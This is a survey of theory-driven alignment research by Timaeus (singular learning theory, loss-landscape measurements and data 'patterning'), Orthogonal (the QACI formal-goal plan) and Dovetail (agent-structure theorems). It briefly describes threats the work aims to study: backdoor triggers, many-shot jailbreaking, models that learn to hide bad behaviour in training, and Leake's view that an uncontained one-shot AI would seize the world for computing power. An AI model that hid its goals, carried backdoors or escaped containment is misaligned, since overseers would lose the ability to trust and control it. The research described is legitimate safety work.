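The reply distinguished two meanings of "phase transition". In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior jumps from one region to another as data accumulates. In a dynamical one, SGD spends time near one critical point of the loss and then moves near another. SLT suggests a way to connect them, because for large n a Bayesian transition mainly requires the LLC to rise, and researchers can estimate the LLC. According to the reply, nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but they were expected to exist. The commenter accepted the distinction and wished people would state which meaning they intended.

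Another worry was that a large network might have too many transitions for detecting them to be useful. Proponents of Timaeus's agenda expected researchers to find the big ones first, such as the point at which a model starts to learn from its prompt. They admitted that the agenda could fail if everything that matters for alignment happened in transitions too small to be practical to detect.

The main evidence came in February 2024. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers, the kind of network used for language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The team estimated the LLC throughout training, marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, and then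 looked for changes in each model that matched. The language model's stages looked like this:

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look back at the previous token |
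| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Researchers were already interested in one type, induction heads, because they help a model learn from its prompt.

The regression model also went through five stages. It first ignored its examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. The stage boundaries were similar when the team repeated the training runs from different random starts.

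This is good evidence that the LLC can reveal changes without anyone knowing in advance what to look for, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the LLC. The team drew the boundaries between stages first, then searched for matching changes with measures chosen for each model. They did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour. The LLC also fell during some stages, whereas in the standard account of a Bayesian learner it rises. Hoogland and colleagues called a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

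Some of the stages were gradual, lasting thousands of steps, so Timaeus stopped calling them phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. It also stopped predicting that all structure forms in such stages, and predicted only that enough does to make the approach worthwhile. Timaeus considered its agenda validated, but the claim that survived was considerably weaker than the one it had set out to test. The sceptics had been right that sharp transitions would not simply carry over from toy networks to larger ones.

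### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalization in neural networks, attended an SLT workshop in June 2023 and was unconvinced. Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) concerns a different claim, that SLT explains why networks generalize. A large network could fit its training data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data, but training usually finds one that works. Supporters of SLT had suggested that this happens because Bayesian learning favours a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalize.

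Skalse attacked the middle step with a made-up model:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, f(x) = 1. Both the constant function f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and most people would call the constant simpler. In this model, however, a single parameter produces x⁴, and the other fourteen can vary freely as long as each of their products is zero. Producing the constant requires five parameters whose product is 1. Skalse concluded that λ is lowest at x⁴, so the model is biased towards the more complex function. Simplicity in SLT therefore depends on how the model's parameters map to functions. SLT alone does not show that this map is helpful in neural networks.

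Murfet, who originated Timaeus's agenda, was at first unsure which solution had the lower coefficient. If there is enough data to determine the whole polynomial, λ is 5/2 for both, because each of the five terms contributes 1/2. The multiplicity is higher at x⁴ (11 compared with 7), which also lowers the free energy, but only by a multiple of log log n. The bias in Skalse's example is therefore real but weaker than Skalse thought. The explanation still fails, because Murfet agreed that one could build a model in which the less simple function had the lower λ.

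Murfet thought that SLT came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, but said that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this second gap was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some introductory posts had given readers the wrong impression, and said that SLT's value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, which Skalse did not dispute.

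Other supporters defended more of the original claim. Liam Carroll, who had written one of the posts in question, called the polynomial pathological and expected λ to track ordinary simplicity fairly well in real networks. Skalse expected this too, but saw it as an extra assumption that somebody has to justify. A professor at the University of Amsterdam objected that λ already accounts for the map from parameters to functions, and that SLT does prove that a Bayesian learner's expected generalization error approaches λ/n. That is true, but Skalse's point was that it doesn't explain why λ should be low for the problems people care about.

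Skalse also objected that SLT's theorems concern infinite data, where older theories already explain generalization. Murfet answered that experiments have to determine how well the formulas work with finite data, and that they had worked surprisingly well in the toy network. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly argues that in a network with very many parameters, the errors with finite data could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. Results from a toy network with 18 parameters cannot rule this out.

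### Heads, tasks and memorization

Timaeus next used the LLC to track in more detail what a network was learning. A single LLC for a whole network is a coarse measure, so *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced versions for individual components and for particular kinds of data. To measure a single attention head, a researcher varies its weights and keeps the rest of the network's weights fixed.

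In the same 3-million-parameter language model, the heads' λ curves started out similar and then diverged. By the end of training, heads that carried out a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower λ than heads that had memorized many short phrases. When the team measured the heads on computer code, they found that some of the induction heads had partly specialized in it. Here λ roughly matched what a person would call simple, as Carroll had expected, although this is one small model.

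Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a case in which a network generalizes first and memorizes later. They trained small transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. The networks memorized the set when it had few tasks, and learned ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, when it had many. With an intermediate number, they learned ridge regression first and then replaced it with the memorized solution.

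The free energy formula suggests why some networks switched from ridge regression to memorizing the training tasks. Ridge regression is simple but slightly inaccurate on these tasks, so networks should use it early in training. Memorizing is more accurate but more complex, so it should take over once there is enough data for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity. The measured LLC of the memorized solution rose with the number of tasks, which would explain why networks with very many tasks never switched. This explanation assumes that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner, but it accounts for all three outcomes with a single trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It also shows why more training can replace a simple, general method with a narrower one.

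### From reading networks to shaping them

In early 2025 Timaeus described its work as "reading", or interpreting what a network has learned, and "writing", or aligning a network through its training data. Developers already shape their models' behaviour by choosing data, such as examples of good answers, but they have little theory for predicting how a given piece of data will change a model's internals. Timaeus argued that data determines the shape of the loss landscape, which guides training and so determines which internal algorithms form. If so, measurements of the landscape could help researchers both interpret networks and choose training data.

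The main new tool was the susceptibility, a physics term for how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance, in this case a slight change in the training data. Researchers sample settings around the trained weights, varying one attention head, and check whether the settings that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a particular token by more than average. A strong relationship shows that the head matters unusually much for that token. *Structural Inference* (2025) measured this for 163,680 tokens in 160 texts. One of the main patterns in the resulting table of heads and tokens linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction heads, so the researchers had recovered a known mechanism from the geometry of the loss.

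Influence functions estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical method inverts a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. In a singular model, the loss is flat in some directions, so the matrix has no inverse. For a large model, the matrix is also too big to compute. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the matrix by sampling weights near the trained ones. In the paper's tests, this method matched the best classical approximations and scaled better with model size.

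In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) inverted the susceptibility calculation. If a table of susceptibilities, χ, predicts how a change in data will alter the network's structure, then an approximate inverse of χ gives the smallest change in data that should produce a desired structure. They first tested this by retraining the 3-million-parameter language model with the tokens most associated with induction counted zero, one, two or four times. They trained four models for each setting. Induction heads hardly formed when the tokens were counted zero times. They formed earlier when the tokens were counted two or four times, and the models trained with a count of four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

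This result is perhaps unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if its training never requires it. In their other experiment, which was a harder test, they trained small transformers to tell whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The networks could fit the training data either by checking the nesting properly or by just checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets, because the data contained no strings such as "))((", for which the two rules give different answers. Most networks learned the counting rule.

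Wang and Murfet calculated which training strings would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, and added more strings of that type. Both rules give the same answer on all of these strings, so the extra data did not simply tell the network which rule to use. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the strings that separate the rules, where a score near 0 means counting and near 1 means proper nesting:

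| Training data | Intended effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as predicted. They raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings moved the networks toward nesting, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. They were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting much more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data was too large a change for the theory, which describes very small changes. Nesting was the more useful result but also the harder one to achieve, and the networks scored only about halfway to proper nesting on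 average.

Skalse's criticism applies less to Patterning than to the early claims about generalization, because Wang and Murfet measured the LLC of each solution instead of assuming that the solution people prefer would have the lower LLC. They still had to assume that SGD finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, which they describe as a hypothesis. They also knew both candidate solutions in advance and had trained examples of each. Someone trying to prevent an unknown bad goal in a large model would lack both that knowledge and the examples.

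### What reached billions of parameters

Timaeus has measured much larger models than it has explained. By February 2025, it had LLC estimation working on models with billions of parameters, partly because a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even at that size. Later that year, it applied Bayesian influence functions to models with billions of parameters too.

The experiments that tie these measurements to known structures are mostly much smaller. The studies of developmental stages and refined LLCs, and the induction experiment in *Patterning*, all used the same 3-million-parameter design. Some susceptibility work has used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. Wang and Murfet report that about half of the token groups that susceptibilities identified in it matched concepts that a more common interpretability method had found in a related 70-million-parameter model.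 This is encouraging because the two methods work very differently. But nobody has yet shown that patterning can be used to choose what a model with billions of parameters learns.

### How money and partners changed the plan

Timaeus's mid-2024 request to Manifund's donors was its first detailed plan for applying SLT to safety. It proposed four projects but raised only about an eighth of the money. Jesse Hoogland's final update in August 2026 recorded what had become of them:

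| Project | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment | Study why training against a hidden bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it better | A position paper; the applied side continued in the patterning research |
| Backdoor detection | Use LLCs on selected data to find hidden triggers | Not built; others succeeded with the related Bayesian influence function |
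| Many-shot jailbreaking | Study how long prompts full of examples can overcome safety training | Not done; related questions went into *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) |
| Understanding-based evaluation | Test how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right | Timaeus worked on it but did not publish it |

Timaeus had planned to finish the evaluation last, in August 2025, because it was meant to draw on the other projects. After the funding shortfall, Timaeus went straight to the evaluation. Hoogland attributed the change to the lack of money and to new possibilities that had come out of other research. Working with UK AISI probably mattered as well, since UK AISI evaluates AI models and so had an interest in better evaluations. In the project, called "singular psychometrics", Timaeus studied whether the LLC could distinguish a model that had memorized a test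 from one that had the skill.

Timaeus took a risk by starting with the last project, and this mostly didn't work. It expected to finish the project by the end of March 2025. Other researchers then independently took up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable, and Timaeus dropped it.

Some of the remaining ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which UK AISI funded. Timaeus and the institute had also been asking how far a thief could compress a model's weights to smuggle them out of a company. The paper takes the classical principle that the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data and extends it to singular models. It proves that a code exists whose extra length depends on the LLC. A network with a low LLC should therefore be easier to compress, which gives the question about stolen weights a theoretical basis.

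Money and partners clearly influenced which applications Timaeus attempted and in what order, but they seem to have influenced the theory much less. Work on the refined LLCs was already under way when Timaeus wrote the proposal, susceptibilities extended them, and patterning inverted susceptibilities, so each step followed from the mathematics of the one before. Timaeus could afford to continue this work because most of its other grants were not tied to a particular project. With full funding, Timaeus might have built a backdoor detector, but this is uncertain because Hoogland also blamed ordinary changes in priorities for the unfinished projects.

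The applications took longer than Timaeus had hoped. In February 2025 it aimed to show concrete safety improvements for leading models within 6 to 12 months. Eleven months later, *Patterning* still steered small transformers that sorted brackets. By the time Hoogland closed the Manifund project, Timaeus had become part of Resolution.

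## Orthogonal and formal-goal alignment

While Timaeus looked for ways to measure networks that people had already trained, Orthogonal asked what goal an AI that nobody had built should have. It called this approach formal-goal alignment.

### Working backwards from a saved world

Orthogonal split the alignment problem into two parts. The first is a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it. The second is an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that serve it. One can judge the goal separately by imagining giving it to a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power. If the oracle would act well, the goal is good, and the remaining task is to build a real machine that approximates the oracle closely enough.

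In May 2023, Tamsin Leake set out the reasons for using formal goals in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. An AI told to promote happiness has to interpret the word, and its concepts may change as it learns or redesigns itself. A formula keeps its meaning through those changes, but it still has to refer to people in the physical world, and most of the difficulty in Orthogonal's plan comes from that requirement.

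Leake used "backchaining", which means starting from an at least remotely plausible story of how the world survives advanced AI and working back to what somebody would have to build. Leake did not expect the plan to succeed in most possible futures, perhaps not even in 10% of them, but thought it would account for most of the futures in which humanity survived.

Leake also thought that people could learn little from today's language models about the systems that matter. On this view, everyone dies soon after somebody publishes a way to make an AI competently pursue a coherent goal, so living people only ever see other kinds of AI. The absence of such a design would then be poor evidence that it is hard to find. One reader replied that progress may be slow simply because inventing such an AI takes more computing power, experiments and research time than people have yet had. The reader's explanation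 is simpler, but it doesn't undermine the plan, which only requires that goal-directed AI is possible and dangerous.

### How QACI asks its question

Orthogonal's candidate for the formal goal is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It defines the goal indirectly, as whatever a particular person would write down after a very long time to think. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, developed it as a conversation between characters from an anime series. It works roughly like this:

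1. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a very large file of random data, the question file.
2. The person opens it. In reality it contains noise, so there is nothing to answer. If it contained readable text, the person would spend about a week on the question and then save an answer file with a recognizable tag.
3. A formula describes the whole world, finds the question file in it, and replaces the noise with a question.
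4. The formula follows this altered world forward to the nearest tagged answer file and reads off what the person wrote.

The interval is the week between the two files. It is counterfactual because the question never appears in the real file.

Leake used files because they can be specified exactly. A formula that referred to diamonds or happiness would need a definition that stays valid under any future physics. A file is a string of bits, and a random gigabyte-long string is very unlikely to occur twice by chance, so it can identify one computer at one moment.

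To see how the search works, suppose the entire world is the eight bits 10110010 and the question file is 1011. One program splits the world into the file, 1011, and everything else, 0010. A second program puts them back together. If the second program receives the replacement file 0001, it builds the world 00010010, and the first program must then find 0001 in it. This check rules out a program that ignores the world and always prints 1011.

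Pairs of programs get more weight if they are short and run quickly. In a typical measure of simplicity, each extra bit of program length halves the weight. A program that contained a gigabyte file would be about eight billion bits longer than one that located it elsewhere.

If the AI asked people what they want, it could manipulate them into giving whatever answer makes it easiest to score well. The QACI interval ends before the AI starts, so the AI can't influence it. Leake took the idea of relying on the user's past self from PreDCA, a scheme within Vanessa Kosoy's research programme.

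### A chain of two weeks

Nobody could work out in a week what an all-powerful AI should do, so the person may answer with a mathematical expression that contains another question to the same person. Let Q(x) be the answer the person would give to question x, and suppose the AI has to choose between two actions, A and B.

The formula starts with a fixed question, x₁: "Return a good way of scoring actions." In the first interval, the person makes some progress and runs out of time. The answer file contains the expression Q(x₂), where x₂ is a page of notes followed by a request to finish the job. In the second interval, the person opens x₂ with no memory of having written it, completes the work and returns a scoring function s, with s(A) = 0.2 and s(B) = 0.9. So

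Q(x₁) = Q(x₂) = s

and an AI that pursues this goal chooses B. Both intervals cover the same calendar week, replayed with different text in the file.

A longer chain works the same way, and the person can also branch it by sending one question to many copies and passing on all their answers. An answer may contain any mathematics the formal language allows, so the person can use the results of calculations that no real computer could finish. The scheme resembles HCH, an older thought experiment in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves.

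### What the 2023 formalization supplies

Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, then wrote the scheme out as one sequence of definitions. Leake and Persson believed that it had most of the critical details filled in. They define how to weight possible locations of a file, how to query the person, and how to turn the answers into a score for every action. Other parts they only "posit", meaning that they state what a part must do and assume that something does it:

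| Part | Supplied | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and replacing a file | A weighting by simplicity, speed, closeness in time and how much past the altered world shares with the original | Whether most of the weight falls on the right file |
| Simplicity | Required properties and a possible definition | The exact measure |
| Physics | A sketch in which a universal quantum computer runs every computable universe | Whether the real world is easy enough to find in it |
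| Answer tags | A list of requirements | A function that meets them |
| Combining scores | A simple average, or possibly a bargaining rule | Which to use |
| The AI | Its input and output | How to build it |

The answer tags depend on a function that people can feasibly run but that would require too much computation for the AI, even with "superintelligently clever tricks". Leake and Persson suggest that people could use a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary ones. That would still rely on there being no shortcut that a much smarter mind could find.

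The formalization is precise enough for someone to find a specific error in it, which is an improvement over a plan in prose. But it consists of definitions, and Leake and Persson do not prove that an oracle maximizing the final score would act well. Leake acknowledged having no education in mathematics and doing this work mainly because hardly anyone else would.

### Finding the right file

The search never returns one certain location. It gives a weight to every place where the file might be, and the final score of an action is an average:

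score(a) = sum over locations of (weight of the location × score of a according to the answer found there)

In the two-action example, suppose the right file has 90% of the weight and a wrong location has the other 10%. The wrong location's "answer" gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Then A gets 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 and B gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the AI still chooses B. The AI would choose A only if the wrong location had more than about 41% of the weight.

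Leake calls accidental errors of this kind "naive mislocations" and hopes that they will act as noise, favouring many different actions while the correct locations all favour similar ones. This is plausible if the right file has a large share of the weight. If it had only a billionth, even weak patterns in the noise could determine the result.

To raise that share, Leake and Persson added two more files, which they call observations. People would make one before the question file and the other after it but before the AI's launch. The observations could contain a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of QACI. A candidate world would have to contain both, with the question file before the second observation. Leake and Persson also let the searches share information, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the underlying physics, so that the formula penalizes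 this complexity only once.

Another concern was whether the counterfactual is well defined. Changing a file while leaving the rest of the world alone creates a slightly impossible situation, and one reader asked whether a long chain would rest on increasingly strange ones. Leake replied that the mathematics might pick out the wrong counterfactual but would always pick one out. This addresses the objection that the counterfactual is vague, but a precise formula for the wrong counterfactual would be as useless as a vague one.

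### Errors along the chain

The risk of an ordinary accident grows with the length of the chain. If each week had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, because the person was hit by a truck or typed nonsense, a chain of 1,000 weeks would fail about 63% of the time. Leake's remedy is redundancy. If each step had three copies and accidents were independent, the chance that all three copies would fail at some step in the chain would be about one in a million.

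Redundancy works much less well against mistakes that the copies share. They are all the same person, so if that person finds a bad idea persuasive, additional copies will probably repeat it. Leake acknowledged that strange ideas might spread through the chain but thought this unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. Another problem is that somebody might launch a hostile superintelligence during one of the imagined weeks, and it could write the answer file itself. Leake had no solution to this and listed it as a problem for others to work on.

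Some readers also doubted that the decision should be left to one person, since even an idealist with that much power might reason badly or turn out to have worse values than expected. One critic preferred a social process that most people could trust. Leake expected a reasonable person to answer with a procedure that lets everyone reflect and choose, rather than with personal preferences. That would reduce the risk of locking in one person's preferences, but that person would still choose the procedure.

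### Hostile hypotheses

The hardest mislocations are deliberate. QACI's formula covers every computable universe, giving more weight to simpler ones, and some of these would contain superintelligent AIs. If such an AI realized that a machine in another universe was using a formula like QACI, it could fill its own universe with copies of the question file, each followed by an answer that served its own goals. The machine would then have to count these copies as possible locations of the real file. Nothing would travel between the universes, so the hostile AI would gain influence only because the machine's formula referred to it.

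Accidental errors partly cancel out, but these would all push in the same direction, which makes the 41% threshold in the example a serious concern. Leake also feared that quantum mechanics might make forgery easy. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, an AI could generate random files until every possible question file existed somewhere.

Leake and Persson proposed several defences. The formula takes only the matching worlds closest in time, which should favour the person's answer over one that an AI forges later. Replacing the simple average with a bargaining rule called Rose might reduce the influence of threats. Leake also hoped that the people inside the intervals would devise a decision theory good enough to deal with the problem. None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much weight hostile worlds would have, and nobody can calculate one until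 the measure of simplicity and the physics are settled.

Leake returned to the problem in a later post, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, and now called hostile hypotheses a probable crux of the goal-design half. A prior is the weight that a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing evidence. The post considers a chatbot that tries to work out what its user would say after long reflection. The chatbot would weight descriptions of what the user believes, rather than programs that might produce the user's behaviour. A hostile hypothesis can imitate the user perfectly until it attacks. Leake hoped that beliefs which fit such a plan would be more complicated than a sincere person's, and so would get less weight.

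Leake described the proposal's mathematics as mostly "pseudomath". People's beliefs have to be roughly consistent for the chatbot to infer anything from them, and Leake noticed that adding rules of inference might bring back the weighting over programs that the proposal was meant to avoid.

### A formula nobody can calculate

Calculating QACI exactly would mean simulating universes from their beginnings, which Leake never intended an AI to do. People often make good guesses about the results of calculations they can't carry out. For example, someone could guess what a friend is thinking about without simulating every atom in the friend's brain. A capable AI should be able to do at least as well, partly because it could ask people for help.

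This answers the objection that the goal is uncomputable, since a reasoner can be uncertain about a fixed mathematical fact and still act on its best guess. It doesn't show that the guesses will be good early enough. Leake wanted a goal that is "eventually aligned", so that any AI above some level of ability would act well. Below that level, an AI might misunderstand the goal and destroy something valuable before its understanding improved. Leake listed getting an AI safely to that level as an unsolved problem.

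A reader of the dialogue thought the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked, and would have preferred a system whose power people could increase gradually. Orthogonal replied that it had recently changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds. A weaker AI might then return something modest, such as written advice on how to get through the dangerous period. That helps if the AI can tell good advice from bad, which still requires guessing what the person would conclude at the end of the chain.

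### Giving the goal to a machine

The second half of the plan is much less developed, at least in public. Leake described a "one-shot" AI that receives the formula, returns one action, such as a computer command, and stops. The action would almost certainly build and launch a better AI that understands it is part of the world it acts on. Leake considered this an easier target than general alignment because the first AI only has to do its best on a math problem.

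The machine itself would not be safe. Leake wrote that, given the chance, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its problem. The plan therefore needs both a good goal and containment so secure that the machine's chosen action is its only way to affect anything.

Nobody knows how to give a trained neural network a formula as its goal. Developers can reward a network for solving mathematical problems when a program can check the solutions, but no program can check a score that depends on simulating universes. Even with a perfect checker, the network could earn the reward while pursuing a different goal. Several early readers thought this problem was the real difficulty, and one doubted that the goal would be much use until somebody solved it.

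Orthogonal defended its approach by arguing that when a plan has two hard parts, it makes sense to work on each while assuming the other can be solved. This is reasonable, and a good formal goal would be progress even if nobody could use it yet. But Orthogonal said little about how to build an AI that would pursue such a goal, because it feared that publishing its ideas would help others build dangerous AI. Outsiders can therefore criticize the goal in detail, but have no comparable account of the AI meant to pursue it.

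### What Orthogonal promised and what followed

Leake's April 2023 announcement, *Orthogonal*, described a nonprofit based in Europe with several full-time researchers and, if money allowed, a fellowship. Leake also hoped to hire people whose work was useful to the agenda but not directly about it, and expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within months to years.

Orthogonal published its theory of change, the dialogue and the formalization within the year. Leake and Persson wrote the formalization together, so QACI was no longer one person's project. A reader made a deck of flashcards for learning the mathematics. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 catalogue of the field, listed three full-time staff on QACI, with a question mark.

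Orthogonal attracted limited outside interest. One commenter on the announcement regretted that few people were discussing the agenda and attributed this to the effort it took to say anything useful about it. Another had at first dismissed Orthogonal as too similar to MIRI but donated $15,000 after reading its main posts, while still giving it a fairly low chance of making a difference.

The fellowship is harder to trace. In March 2026, Orthogonal's donation page still described it as a hope that depended on funding. But the page repeated the 2023 announcement almost word for word, including the line about several researchers who intended to work full-time, so it was probably out of date and is weak evidence of the fellowship's status in 2026.

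Orthogonal produced a detailed candidate goal within months. It has not published a solution to the hostile hypotheses or a way to build the AI, and the plan cannot work without both. The "months to years" timeline for significant progress is too loose to judge as of late 2026, although "months" now looks optimistic.

### Orthogonal in 2026

Orthogonal's donation page was open in March 2026, with Ashgro as its host, and showed two donors. Leake's Alignment Forum profile still listed the role "co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal" that year. Neither page gives a current budget or a staff list.

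Some grantmakers were also still interested in Orthogonal. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a 2026 post by someone distributing a private donor's money through Lightcone Commons, lists Orthogonal first among examples of technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. The author expected most grants to be under $50,000, far less than Orthogonal received in 2023. According to a footnote next to Orthogonal's name, italics mark groups the author has supported with money or time, so the author was probably already a supporter. The author also shares much of Orthogonal's outlook, including its belief that interpretability research is mostly harmful. The list includes Abram Demski's earlier work at MIRI, so being on it does not prove that a project is still running.

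Orthogonal has treated unlisted posts as a reasonable default since its launch, so its public output may understate how much it has done.

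## Dovetail Research and the mathematics of agent structure

Dovetail Research asks whether a system that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes must contain the parts people associate with an agent, such as a model of the world and a representation of its goals. The group calls this the agent structure problem.

### Behaviour and structure

The question is older than Dovetail. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote a short post about it in 2019. John Wentworth then popularized it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. In early 2024, Alex Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp to look for a theorem. They worked a few hours a week and didn't find one, but Altair described what such a theorem might look like in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*.

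In Altair's terms, a system behaves like an agent if its presence pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes across many different environments. It has agent structure if it contains three parts: a world model that it updates with new observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the effects of various actions, and a representation of values used to select the best result.

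Dovetail's *Agent* gives an informal argument that the behaviour requires a world model. Actions that help in one environment can do harm in another, so a system that succeeds in all of them must use its observations to work out which one it is in. The argument holds only if the environments are varied enough. For example, a machine can get out of any maze without loops by following the left wall, so it doesn't need a map.

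Many arguments about AI risk involve informal estimates of how likely training is to produce a particular kind of machine, such as one that hides its goals during training. Altair wants to turn these estimates into theorems. If agent-like behaviour implies agent structure, a developer could infer from a network's performance that it is at least somewhat agentic. Altair would find a disproof equally exciting, because it would mean that some systems perform reliably without being agents at all, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

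A theorem could also help settle what the word "agent" should mean. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, which persuaded many people to adopt it. Altair hopes that an intuitive definition of robust success will single out one kind of structure in the same way.

### A table that imitates an agent

Suppose an agent receives 20 observations, each a 0 or a 1, and then acts. Somebody could record its action for every possible sequence and build a machine that looks up the recorded action. The machine would act exactly like the agent without having a world model, plans or values, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system has them.

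However, the table would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, and each further observation would double that number, to more than a billion at 30 observations. A program can be far smaller if the right actions follow a pattern. For example, if the agent acts only when it has seen an odd number of 1s, a program needs to remember only one bit, however long the sequence gets.

Altair therefore proposes to consider only systems below a certain description length. This excludes large tables, and any system that still performs well must exploit some regularity in the task. No ten-line program does well at a hard task, so Altair would always set the limit high enough to include at least one true agent.

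Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a machine learning model must have, given its number of parameters, running time and performance. Ideally, this minimum would rise as the model ran for longer and came closer to perfect performance. He doesn't call this a conjecture yet because he hasn't defined most of the quantities in it, including "amount of agent structure".

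A size limit rules out lookup tables, but most of the difficulty is in proving that the remaining programs have a world model, plans and values. The odd-number program, for example, is short and has some structure, but nobody would call it an agent.

### The good regulator theorem

Dovetail's members began with two older theorems that already seemed to prove part of this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. Alfred Harwood, who had been on Altair's AI Safety Camp team, worked through the proof in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* and found that it proves much less than they claimed.

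A thermostat illustrates the setup. The weather is random, the thermostat measures it perfectly and adjusts its setting, and the weather and the setting together determine the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by Shannon entropy, and uses no unnecessary randomness.

Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of weather. The thermostat produces 20°C in two of them. In the third, it tosses a coin between a setting that gives 20°C and one that gives 15°C. The room is at 20°C with probability 5/6, and the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always chose the 20°C setting, the entropy would be zero, so tossing the coin can't be optimal. A coin toss between two settings that both gave 20°C would also keep the entropy at zero, but the simplicity condition excludes it. The theorem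 proves only that a good regulator always responds to the same weather in the same way.

A good regulator need not model anything. If one setting gives 20°C in all weather, a thermostat stuck on that setting is a good regulator, even though its state contains no information about the weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth wrote that the original 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper, and he proposed a stronger version of the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from Altair's first fellowship, extended the original theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge of their surroundings. This makes the setup more realistic but doesn't by itself answer the objection that a good regulator may not need a model.

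### The internal model principle

The internal model principle comes from control theory. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains an abstract version by W. M. Wonham, in which a controller and its environment change together according to a fixed rule and remain within a set of good states. Wonham makes two further assumptions:

- **Feedback:** while all is well, the controller's next state depends only on its current one, because it receives an error signal only when something goes wrong.
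- **Detectability:** someone who knew the rule and watched only the controller for long enough could work out the state in which the whole system started.

Each good state in which the system remains therefore has its own controller state, so an observer could track the whole system by watching the controller. If two good states shared a controller state, then by the feedback assumption their controller states would also match at every later step. An observer could then never tell the two starting states apart, which detectability rules out.

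The proof is so short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. When a reader objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, Harwood largely agreed. He added that Wonham's real claim is that working controllers meet these conditions in practice. But systems that control nothing can meet them too. For example, if two clocks always show the same time, and the states in which they agree are counted as good, either clock meets the conditions for a controller and would count as containing a model of the other.

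Imran Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that both theorems define a model too loosely to show that agents need one. He says a real model gives the agent usable predictions about the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, though they accept that the model may be trivial.

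### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

A stronger result came from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. These estimates are predictions, so the definition addresses much of Thobani's complaint.

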